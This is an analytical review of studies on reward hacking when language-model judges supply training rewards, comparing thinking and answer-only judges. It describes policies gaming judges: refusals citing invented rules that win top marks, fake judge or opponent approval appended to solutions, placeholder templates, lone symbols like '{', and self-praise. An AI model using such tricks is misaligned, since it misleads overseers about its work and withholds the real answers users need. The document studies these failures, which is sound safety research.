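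In this case, GPT-4.1 had written its own answer before judging, as the instructions for hard questions require. But it had already read the policy's version of the request, and its own answer also met the demands the policy had invented. Solving the task first gives little protection if the answer being judged can change how the judge interprets the task.

### Better judgment or shared mistakes?

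Thinking may have helped the small judges by removing their own errors. Alternatively, distillation may have passed on the gold judge's blind spots, so the policy's tricks worked on the gold judge too and no longer showed up in its scores.

Both could happen at once. Suppose a policy can write three kinds of letter, which receive the following marks. The numbers are invented.

| Letter | True quality | Answer-only judge | Thinking judge | Gold judge |
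|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Attempt padded with impressive phrases | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Refusal citing an invented rule | 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

A policy trained with the answer-only judge learns to pad its letters. Its reward rises from 6 to 9 while the gold mark falls from 6 to 4, so the hacking is easy to see. The thinking judge scores padding correctly, so padding no longer raises the reward. If the policy keeps searching and finds the refusal, both its reward and the gold mark rise from 6 to 9, while the true quality of its letters falls to zero. The policy is then exploiting an error that the small judge shares with the gold judge, instead of one that only the small judge made. A developer watching the gold mark would have stopped the first run early and let the second one continue.

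The effort comparison and the milder decline under the 1.7-billion-parameter thinking judge both suggest that thinking removed some errors. Policies found errors in every answer-only judge that the gold judge didn't share. If the larger distilled judges had kept many such errors, policies would probably have found them too in up to 1,200 steps of training, and the gold judge's marks would have fallen.

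The content of the answers is the best evidence that the judges share mistakes, since no sensible reader would give 9 out of 9 to a refusal to write a harmless essay. A comparison with judges trained without distillation also suggests this. The 8-billion-parameter one agreed with the gold judge about as often as the distilled 4-billion-parameter one did, yet only training against the distilled judge raised the gold judge's marks. Those marks may have risen because the distilled judge made the same errors as the gold judge on strange answers, rather than because it made few errors on ordinary ones.

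But distillation could also have taught the judges better judging habits. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team and two Chinese universities, reports that judges trained only to give correct verdicts often reach them for the wrong reasons, which makes them less reliable when they supply rewards. The researchers measured how well a judge's reasons matched human ones and found that training on verdicts alone made the match worse. Adding this measure to the judge's reward reversed the decline and improved benchmark results by an average of 5% over verdict-only training. *R-Align* (2026) rewards a judge only if its verdict is correct and a meta-judge approves its reasoning. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the judges trained without distillation were rewarded only for their marks, so they may have learned shortcuts that a policy could exploit.

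Distilling the judges from another capable model's reasoning, while still grading the policies with gpt-oss-120b, could help separate these explanations. If the gold scores kept rising, imitating the grader would not be essential. If they fell, the original result would owe much to the resemblance between the training judges and the grader. Even if the scores rose, the models might share a blind spot that each acquired separately.

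Liu and colleagues did not use GPT-4.1's reasoning to train their judges, yet tricks learned by training against a small Qwen3 judge also fooled GPT-4.1. So the weakness isn't limited to gpt-oss-120b, and the Qwen3 judges may have had it before distillation.

### Tricks that transfer between judges

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides firmer evidence of shared blind spots because it used school mathematics problems with an answer key. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote answers, judged them without seeing the key, and was trained with DPO to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou turned off the policy's reasoning to make the problems harder for it, and it answered only about 20% correctly. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the policy's answers, up from 72%, but the policy was no more accurate.

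Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had not supplied rewards. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

None of these judges had learned from another's reasoning in the experiment, so judges can share mistakes without distillation. Requiring an answer to satisfy judges from all three model families to earn a reward didn't solve the problem. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that took no part in training accepted 85% of the resulting wrong answers, up from 56% before. In a design like Liu and colleagues', this larger judge could have served as the gold judge, and its verdicts would have suggested that the policy was improving.

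A control run in which the reward came from the answer key didn't inflate the judge's acceptance rate, so the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts. But when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, in five runs that differed only in random seed, three showed clear hacking and two showed none. Comparing judges on one run each could therefore be misleading.

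Zhou also found that the order of the judge's work mattered. The Qwen3-4B judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject the policy's answer if uncertain. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the policy's. It could see the policy's answer in both cases, so it could evidently solve the problems but tended to go along with an answer it was checking.

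More thinking might give uneven protection because a long chain of thought that follows the policy's solution step by step can repeat its mistakes, while a short independent solution can expose them. When Zhou trained a policy on the verdicts of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

But the judge has to be able to solve the problem. In one test, where the judge picked the best of 16 programs, solving the task independently first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse. The method also needs an answer that the judge can match with its own, and two good essays on the same subject may have nothing in common. The invented demands in the screenshot example also show that the judge's own attempt isn't always independent.

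### Hacked thinking judges in other training runs

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind observed a policy hacking a judge that reasons, on a task where they could check correctness. Their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, mainly studies a method that adds a critic, but they trained this policy on the judge's verdicts alone. The policy was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge reasoned step by step about each solution to a competition-style mathematics problem eight separate times, and the reward was the share of the eight verdicts in favor.

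The reward kept rising, but the policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73% and then fell. With an answer key as the reward, the peak was about 77%. The judge also became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, although its parameters never changed. Neither letting the judge think nor averaging eight votes prevented this.

The policy learned to insert text that imitated the judge or an opponent who had found no mistakes. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also used an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. Some of this resembles the self-praise that Liu and colleagues found, though the policies, judges and tasks were different.

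In one problem, nine letters are added in order to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The eighth letter has been typed by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy assumed that the ninth letter would always come next and got 128. The correct answer is 704, because the ninth letter may already be done or may arrive later in the afternoon. After its solution, the policy added a long series of fake approving comments, written as if by a judge and an opponent. The real judge went through the solution, repeated the faulty assumption and accepted the answer.

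As training continued, the judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since the judge was frozen, the policy's answers must have caused the change. A policy can therefore learn to write answers that reduce the compute its judge uses.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its chain of thought and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Policies hacked this judge faster. So thinking delayed exploitation in this experiment but did not prevent it. This fits the idea that thinking removes some of a judge's errors and leaves others for a policy to exploit later.

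In a preliminary experiment, the policy hacked the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed them one at a time, because its choice between the two depended on things other than correctness. Liu and colleagues saw no such difference between their pairwise and single-solution thinking judges, but their gold judge might not have detected one.

Testing a policy on new problems doesn't necessarily reveal hacking either. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards from the answer key did. They suggest that a trick for persuading the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. High marks on the 1,000 held-out requests in Liu and colleagues' experiment could therefore still come from hacking.

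A more unusual failure occurred in *Debate as Reward* (2026), where a policy was supposed to propose scientific ideas and a judge compared them with the abstract of a real paper. The policy learned to submit a template with placeholders where the explanation and answer should have been. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract and gave the policy full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data) and then climbed to nearly 1 by the eleventh. The researchers found the problem by reading answers that had earned full marks, and then changed the judge.

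A scalar reward model can't be exploited in this way because it doesn't write anything. The sudden rise in reward also resembles the late jump in gold marks that Liu and colleagues saw. Such a jump can come from real learning, but it is a good reason to read some of the answers.

A judge's training can also introduce weaknesses. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to check mathematical answers, and it did well on a fixed test set. During policy training, its rewards diverged from those of GPT-4o, the gold judge. The policy's accuracy fell and training eventually collapsed. The same judge without fine-tuning did not cause a collapse.

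### What human ratings would add

Liu and colleagues did not collect human ratings of their policies' answers. Ratings from several points in training would show whether the slow rise in gold marks before step 700 came from better answers. If so, a thinking judge might produce a better policy than an answer-only judge, as long as the developer stopped training in time. If the ratings were already falling during that rise, the thinking judges would only have made the hacking harder to see. Ratings would also show whether the two Qwen policies had improved or had learned tricks that were harder to notice.

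Human ratings of a few hundred answers from each of several checkpoints could be enough to find the point where refusals replaced essays, because a person can tell at once that an essay is missing. Less obvious tricks would be harder to catch, because people can also be misled. Kenton and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback led models to write convincing answers that contained false claims.

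Human ratings could also help explain why Raychev and colleagues, who trained policies to write stories, found that answer-only judges usually gave the better reward. The two studies used different gold judges, so without an independent measure of quality, it is hard to know how much of the disagreement comes from the training judges and how much from the gold judges.

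## When does a judge that only answers give the better reward?

In October 2026, seven months after Liu and colleagues published their results, Raychev and colleagues reported nearly the opposite for policies trained to write short stories. The gold judge usually rated policies trained with answer-only judges higher than those trained with thinking judges, even though the thinking judges were more accurate on a fixed test.

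### How the story-writing experiment worked

The researchers used LitBench, a collection of pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt, in which the story with more votes counts as the better one. They trained the gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on 21,000 of these pairs to name the better story without reasoning first. The gold judge then labeled about 21,800 other pairs of human-written stories, and the training judges learned from those labels.

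The training judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges were trained to imitate the gold judge's verdicts. The thinking judges were trained with GRPO, writing eight judgments per pair and earning a reward for each correct verdict, regardless of the reasoning. The researchers also gave a bonus when a judge was right in both orders of the two stories, but later worked out that it had almost no effect. This was because the bonus doubled the reward of every correct judgment in a group, and GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which also doubled.

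The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and they wrote stories without reasoning first. The researchers trained them with online DPO on the judge's choices between pairs of their new stories, using a frozen reference model to limit how far they drifted. Because the pairs came from the current policy, the judge had to assess writing that moved steadily away from the human stories it was trained on. The researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if its choices conflicted.

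Training lasted about 460 steps. The researchers saved a sample of stories every ten steps, had the gold judge compare samples from different policies and stages of training, and converted the results into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

### Higher accuracy, lower-rated policies

On held-out pairs of human stories, the thinking judges at every size agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did. But in policy training, the answer-only judges did better in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows how far ahead the answer-only judge's policy was, with each policy at its peak.

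| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
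| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons, and five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. Averaging each run's five best samples gave the same seven-to-one split and an average lead of 107 points, so a lucky peak doesn't explain the pattern.

But each row compares just one training run with another. The intervals show how much the ratings depend on which comparisons the gold judge made, not how much they would change if the training were repeated. In Zhou's experiment, changing only the random seed changed whether a policy hacked its judge. The rows also aren't independent. Four of them use 4-billion-parameter judges, so a quirk in one of those judges could have affected half the table.

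Policies trained with thinking judges also lost more of their gains. Their gold ratings fell by an average of 130 points from peak to final sample, compared with 60 for the others. One run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge showed overoptimization as Gao and colleagues described it. The policy's gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while the thinking judge's rating of it kept rising.

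Larger policies reached that stage sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy near step 130. A more capable policy may find a judge's errors faster, which would affect how much judge compute a developer needs.

The result was different for judges not trained on the gold judge's labels. With ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models as judges, the policy peaked at 542 when the judge reasoned and at 476 when it didn't. Kenton and colleagues also used a judge with no special training, and policies hacked it faster when its chain of thought was turned off. So reasoning may well help an ordinary model that a developer only prompts to judge. In the story experiment, training improved both kinds of judge, but it improved the answer-only ones more.

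### How a more accurate judge can be a worse reward

In the clearest case, Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge every 50 steps of its training and used the saved versions to train separate policies. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300. But the policy trained with the step-250 version scored higher with the gold judge than the one trained with the step-300 version, so choosing the version with the best test score would have given the worse reward.

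The mathematics of DPO helps explain how this can happen. Take two stories, and let Δ measure how much the policy has come to favor the truly better one, relative to the reference model. If the judge picks the right story, the loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to the reference model. If the judge picks the wrong one, the loss is −log σ(−βΔ). The gradients of the two losses differ by exactly

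β × (the gradient of Δ).

A wrong verdict therefore does damage in proportion to how strongly the policy's parameters affect Δ for that pair. If the two stories are almost identical, the gradient is small and the error hardly matters. If one story has a distinctive feature, such as ending on a moral, the error pushes the policy toward or away from that feature. Repeated errors in favor of the same feature add up, but static accuracy weights every error equally.

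*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly argues that in reinforcement learning, some wrong rankings are harmless and a few help the policy. It tests a measure that weights each error by the harm it is expected to do in training. This measure usually predicted a policy's final performance better than plain accuracy did, but the relationship was sometimes still weak.

Developers have run into this problem with other kinds of reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy strongly predicts how well a reward model does in best-of-n sampling, where the policy doesn't change. It also found that in reinforcement learning, it matters whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that weaknesses specific to each model, such as how easily a policy could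 hack it, mattered more than benchmark scores. The policy trained with the smallest reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers.

Training thinking judges on verdicts may also teach them bad reasons. Raychev and colleagues suggest that their judges may have learned reasoning that leads to the right verdict on human stories but becomes unreliable on a policy's stories. They did not test this, but *R-Align* provides evidence from other judges. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic of two replies, but does so because that reply has bullet points. The judge still gets full credit for the verdict, and a policy that trains on such verdicts will learn to write bullet points.

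*R-Align* measured how often a judge's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the point of a reference explanation. After reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. The share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%.

The same researchers then compared the untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with RRM-32B, a larger thinking judge that scored about the same on three benchmarks. RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. Rewards rose steadily with both judges, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with the Qwen3 judge kept improving on outside benchmarks.

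Across all the judges used to train policies, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at only 0.37 with the average performance of the resulting policy. The share of cases with both a correct verdict and sound reasons correlated at 0.95. That correlation rests on only about seven judges, and the collapse under RRM-32B could account for much of it. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference explanations and decided which reasons matched them, so the measure favors judges that reason as Gemini does.

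### How much the gold ratings prove

In the story experiment, Raychev and colleagues used GRPO to train the thinking judges but not the answer-only ones, so the thinking judges' weakness could come from GRPO instead of from thinking. A developer can also train an answer-only judge with GRPO, by sampling its one-word verdicts and rewarding the correct ones, but the experiment didn't include such a judge.

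The choice of gold judge is a bigger problem. It was an answer-only Qwen3 model trained to imitate labels, and the answer-only training judges were smaller Qwen3 models trained in the same way on its verdicts. The researchers suggest that trained judges may fall back on the original Qwen3 models' preferences when they score unfamiliar stories. If so, the gold judge and the answer-only judges might share similar preferences, and a policy that exploited them would appear to improve. This could be checked by comparing the gold judge with the 32-billion-parameter model it was trained from, on stories from early and late in the policy's training. Much closer agreement on the late stories would support the suspicion.

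A small follow-up used a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that also answered without reasoning. It compared the best stories from answer-only and thinking runs on 40 prompts in each of two settings, and picked the answer-only story in 42 of 80 comparisons. Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive, since the 95% interval for that share runs from 42% to 63%.

In both settings, the second judge preferred the answer-only policy less often than the gold ratings imply. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the gold judge rated the answer-only policy 135 points higher, which implies it should win about 69% of comparisons. The second judge preferred it in 17 of 40, or 43% (interval 29% to 58%). With 14-billion-parameter judges, the gold lead of 269 points implies a win rate of about 82%, and the second judge preferred the answer-only policy in 25 of 40, or 63% (interval 47% to 76%).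 Both intervals lie entirely below the implied win rates. The second judge used a different rubric and saw each pair in only one order, so it isn't a neutral standard either. But much of the answer-only lead seems to depend on which judge does the grading.

The stories also give reason for doubt. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. They also repeated lines more often than the stories from the matching thinking run, although stories grew more alike under both kinds of judge. A reader might like two of these stories and notice the repetition only after reading more. The training judge and the gold judge saw only two stories at a time, so more reasoning about each pair wouldn't have revealed the problem.

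### Why the two studies disagree

The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Raychev and colleagues differ in at least five ways that could matter.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How thinking judges learned to reason | Copied the gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO on verdicts alone |
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons | Qwen3-32B, answer-only, trained on Reddit votes |
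| Task | Many kinds of user request | Short stories |
| Policy training | GRPO, mostly on marks from 0 to 9 | Online DPO on choices between two stories |
| Length | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |

**Source of the reasoning.** The studies agree more on this point than their main findings suggest. Liu and colleagues also trained thinking judges with GRPO alone, and policies hacked those judges much as they hacked answer-only ones. The thinking judges in the story experiment were trained the same way. They couldn't have copied the gold judge's reasoning, because the gold judge didn't write any.

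Raychev and colleagues tried teaching a 4-billion-parameter judge to copy the reasoning of the ordinary Qwen3-32B. The judge reached 64.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% with GRPO, probably because the ordinary model had never learned what Reddit voters like. They used GRPO for the judges in their main runs, so neither study tested a story judge that had learned its reasoning from a good teacher.

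**Type of gold judge.** In both studies, the judges most like the gold judge did best. Liu and colleagues' successful judges had copied its reasoning, and Raychev and colleagues' had copied its practice of answering immediately. Either kind of copying can also pass on the gold judge's errors. *R-Align* found that gpt-oss-120b gave unsound reasons for 38% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, so a judge that learns from its reasoning will learn some unsound reasons too.

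Similarity in format can't be the whole explanation, though. The ordinary Qwen3 judges trained better policies when they reasoned, even though the gold judge that rated those policies gave only answers. If an answer-only gold judge simply favored policies from answer-only judges, the Qwen3 judges should have trained better policies without reasoning.

A judge of short stories has fewer claims to check than a judge of mathematics or code, and the votes behind LitBench partly reflect taste. When a judge reasons about taste, it may mostly produce arguments for its first impression. This would explain why thinking helped little, but not why thinking judges were more accurate on human stories and then did worse in training. Judges of creative writing can also be fooled by the tricks that Liu and colleagues found, since their refusing policy did well on a creative writing benchmark.

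The training method may have protected the answer-only judges in the story experiment. A preference too weak to hold when the order of the two stories was swapped usually produced no update, whereas under GRPO a policy can learn from a trick that raises its score only slightly. But Liu and colleagues' policy also hacked an answer-only judge that compared answers in pairs, so a policy can exploit an answer-only judge even when the judge doesn't give scores.

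Raychev and colleagues may have stopped training too early to see a collapse. Their story policies wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts per step, or about 177,000 over 460 steps. Liu and colleagues' longest runs, with a batch of 1,024, produced at least 1.2 million answers, about seven times as many. With their answer-only judges, gold marks also rose at first but later collapsed.

Another of their results supports this. In runs that varied β with an answer-only judge, the policy least constrained to stay close to the reference model earned the highest gold rating, peaking at 1,122, compared with about 378 for the most constrained policy. If the policies had been deep into overoptimization, loosening the constraint should have lowered their ratings. However, training length can't explain why the thinking judges did badly, because the larger policies trained with them were already declining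 well before step 460.

Most likely, the thinking judges in the story experiment were weak because they had learned only to get verdicts right, and the answer-only judges looked strong partly because training was short and partly because the gold judge resembled them. Neither study shows which kind of judge would lead to the answers people like best.

### Other training comparisons

*RRC* used a different grader to compare judges with and without reasoning. Its reasoning judges learned from explanations that people had written for HelpSteer3, rather than from a gold judge or their own successful guesses. It tested the policies on five benchmarks, two of which, in general knowledge and mathematics, have answer keys. With two judge sizes and policies that did or didn't reason, there were 20 comparisons. Removing the judge's reasoning improved the policy in 14, made it worse in five and made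 no difference in one. All but two of the differences were smaller than two percentage points, so the two kinds of judge were about equally useful.

The researchers believe the way the experiment turned verdicts into rewards put thinking judges at a disadvantage. The reward was the probability the judge gave to the policy's answer being better than a reference answer. An answer-only judge might give one answer 60% and another 85%. A thinking judge writes several paragraphs arguing for one side before its verdict, so its probability is usually close to 0 or 100%. Two answers that both beat the reference then earn almost the same reward, even if one is much better.

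When the researchers instead rewarded each answer for the number of others it beat, the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of ordinary requests, rose from 31.4% to 36.4% with the smaller thinking judge. They didn't try this with an answer-only judge, so the gain may have little to do with reasoning. But it shows that a developer can waste a thinking judge's extra compute by turning its verdicts into rewards in the wrong way. Liu and colleagues could have had the same problem, since they averaged marks weighted by probability, yet their distilled thinking judges did well under the gold judge.

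In *Writing-Zero*, a judge that wrote out its reasons was less accurate than one that only gave a score, but it trained the better policy. The task was creative and everyday writing, mostly in Chinese. The reasoning judge, which had 32 billion parameters, wrote principles and a critique before scoring two answers. It chose the better piece of creative writing 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for a scalar reward model trained on far more data.

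The policy trained with the scalar model began to produce gibberish, and it added about seven times as much text praising or justifying its own answers as the policy trained with the critique-writing judge did. A separate evaluation model, which the researchers had checked against human ratings, scored the scalar-trained policy lower, at 2.83 to 3.84. But the public benchmark WritingBench scored it higher, at 8.87 to 8.29.

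This comparison doesn't isolate reasoning either, because one judge scored answers singly and the other in pairs, and the policies were trained with different algorithms. But the scalar judge lost even though the evaluation model was also a scalar model. The researchers also asked people to compare two policies that had started from a better-prepared model. The raters preferred the critique-writing judge's policy in 28 of 166 comparisons and the scalar model's in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated the rest equal.

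### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of thinking, an experiment would have to train both kinds of judge from the same model, on the same labels, and by the same method, such as GRPO on verdicts. The labels should come from people, so that neither judge learns the errors of the model that later grades the policies. A third judge could learn its reasoning from a capable model that takes no part in the grading, which would show whether the quality of the reasoning matters more than its presence.

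The policies would then need the same starting model, prompts, algorithm and number of steps, and training should continue well after the first policy starts to decline. Each condition needs several runs with different random seeds. Two gold judges, one that reasons and one that doesn't, should rate every policy, and both should come from a different model family than the training judges. If the winning training judge changes with the gold judge, the two studies disagree mostly because of how they graded the policies. If the same training judge wins under both and human readers agree, the difference probably comes from the reasoning itself.

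A first step that needs no new training would be to grade the existing stories again. Raychev and colleagues saved samples from throughout their runs, which a thinking gold judge could rate. Human readers could also rate a few hundred stories, as long as each reader saw enough from one policy to notice that nearly all of them open with the same line.

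## Which of a judge's errors does training find, and does a stronger judge remove them?

A judge can make many errors that a policy never exploits. Training can reinforce a bad pattern only if the policy happens to write it and the judge rewards it. Extra judge compute affects only what the judge rewards, so how much it helps depends on what the policy tends to write.

### Predicting the first exploit

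In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues combined the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on the pattern

Exposure estimates how many bad answers of a given kind will earn a reward at each early training step. It is the number of answers per step multiplied by how often the policy gives that kind of answer and how often the judge accepts it, with both rates measured before training. In one run, the policy wrote 256 answers per step. It answered with a lone "{" 2.58% of the time, and the judge accepted this on 69% of problems, for an exposure of 4.6. It wrote only "Thought process:" 0.56% of the time, and the judge accepted that on 86% of problems, for an exposure of 1.2. The judge accepted "Thought process:" more often, but the policy exploited "{" first.

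The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. On its own, it produced only 19 answers in about 175,000 samples that matched any of the study's 14 bad patterns, which included lone symbols, gibberish and bare assurances. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with bad ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these rates across three versions of the policy so that each pattern appeared at each rate once.

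The 36 main GRPO runs, each 300 steps long, used seven judges to check the policy's answers to mathematics problems against reference answers. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and was the policy's most frequent bad pattern in only 2. The judges' static accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance, although that comparison included only four judges.

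The bad examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer would overlook. Six further runs, including the one with "{" above, each used only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the data. The pairs were chosen so that exposure disagreed with either the false-positive rate or the policy's habits, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

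All this evidence comes from one small policy and from patterns that were already known. But policies can also find such patterns without being seeded with them. In Huang and colleagues' longer runs, a 7-billion-parameter policy began to exploit a fine-tuned judge with single symbols and gibberish after about 450 steps.

Correcting one of a judge's errors may only lead the policy to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated two of the runs in which the policy had exploited the judge, this time automatically rejecting the pattern that had been exploited first. Both policies exploited a different pattern, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. If extra reasoning removes the error that training finds most easily, it could delay exploitation just as briefly.

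Exposure also predicts little about what happens after the first exploit. In the run above, "{" began rising sharply at step 40, but "Thought process:" followed at step 170 and had replaced it by the end. Once most answers in a group are "{", a pattern that the judge accepts more often than "{" earns an above-average reward. An error that looks harmless at the start because the policy rarely triggers it can therefore become the main exploit later.

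### Why policies exploited judges only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the original policy had solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved it five to seven times. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven of those pairs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

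Under GRPO, an accepted fake is worth more when the other answers in its group fail. Suppose a group of eight contains seven honest failures and one "{" that fools the judge. The "{" gets an advantage of about +2.5. If the problem is easy and six honest answers also earn a reward, the same "{" gets only about +0.35. In general, when the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

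√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of the answers to easy ones. An accepted fake therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems that it had on easy ones.

Each fake the judge rejects pushes the policy away from that pattern, so on average a pattern gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. A trick that works half the time gains ground on hard problems, where the judge accepts few of the policy's answers, but not on easy ones, where it accepts most of them. In one run, a fake system message fooled the judge 30% of the time but didn't spread, because that was only slightly above the 26% of all answers the judge was already accepting.

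This has an awkward consequence for stronger judges. A judge that catches more ordinary mistakes accepts fewer answers, which makes any trick that still works more valuable. If the share of accepted answers in a group fell from 40% to 20%, the advantage of an accepted fake would rise from about 1.1 to 1.9. (The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast between them.)

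### Which judges reasoned first?

Three of the seven judges are especially relevant to whether reasoning helps. The table shows how they did in their hard-problem runs.

| Judge | Reasons before its verdict | Static accuracy | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | Yes | 97.9% | 63% | 61% | 3 of 3 |
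| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Yes | 93.3% | 13% | 37% | 1 of 3 |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion | No | 98.5% | 0.4% or less | 0.4% or less | 0 of 3 |

The smallest judge, xVerify, was both the most accurate and the hardest to exploit. Its developers trained it specifically to compare answers with a reference, and it had at most 16 tokens for its verdict. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy against a 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, and the average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. A judge with a reference answer evidently doesn't need to reason to resist these patterns. But xVerify differs from the other two judges in training and size, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning made them weaker.

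R1-Distill-Verifier, a fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek model below it, was more accurate than that model on ordinary answers but much more likely to accept "{". Both write a chain of thought, so the difference must come from something else. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Distill-Verifier on about 20,000 judgments that agreed with GPT-4o, partly to stop it from overthinking.

The prompts may also have contributed, because only the fine-tuned judge saw the original question. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, deleting the question from the prompt of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge cut its acceptance of meaningless answers from 79% to 3% on one set of math problems.

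Results from newer models also suggest that a judge's error can disappear without more reasoning. Lyu and colleagues tested two recent Qwen models with thinking turned off. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 85% of problems but almost never accepted the other bad patterns. With the same prompt, Qwen3.8-27B accepted each bad pattern on at most 1.5% of problems.

### A weaker and a stronger judge

The errors that matter in open-ended tasks are usually harder to recognize than lone symbols. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". The judge decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight.

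The researchers compared two training judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the verdicts but supplied no rewards. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. gpt-oss-120b agreed with it on 92% of both.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credited ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejected four, the rate would be 40%.

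| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. This also happened in medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies. With the stronger judge, the two scores rose together.

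The policies routinely write answers that meet only part of a criterion, so such errors come up often from the first step, without a policy having to find a rare string by chance. In about 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In about 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left unsupported. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea, or a mention of the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

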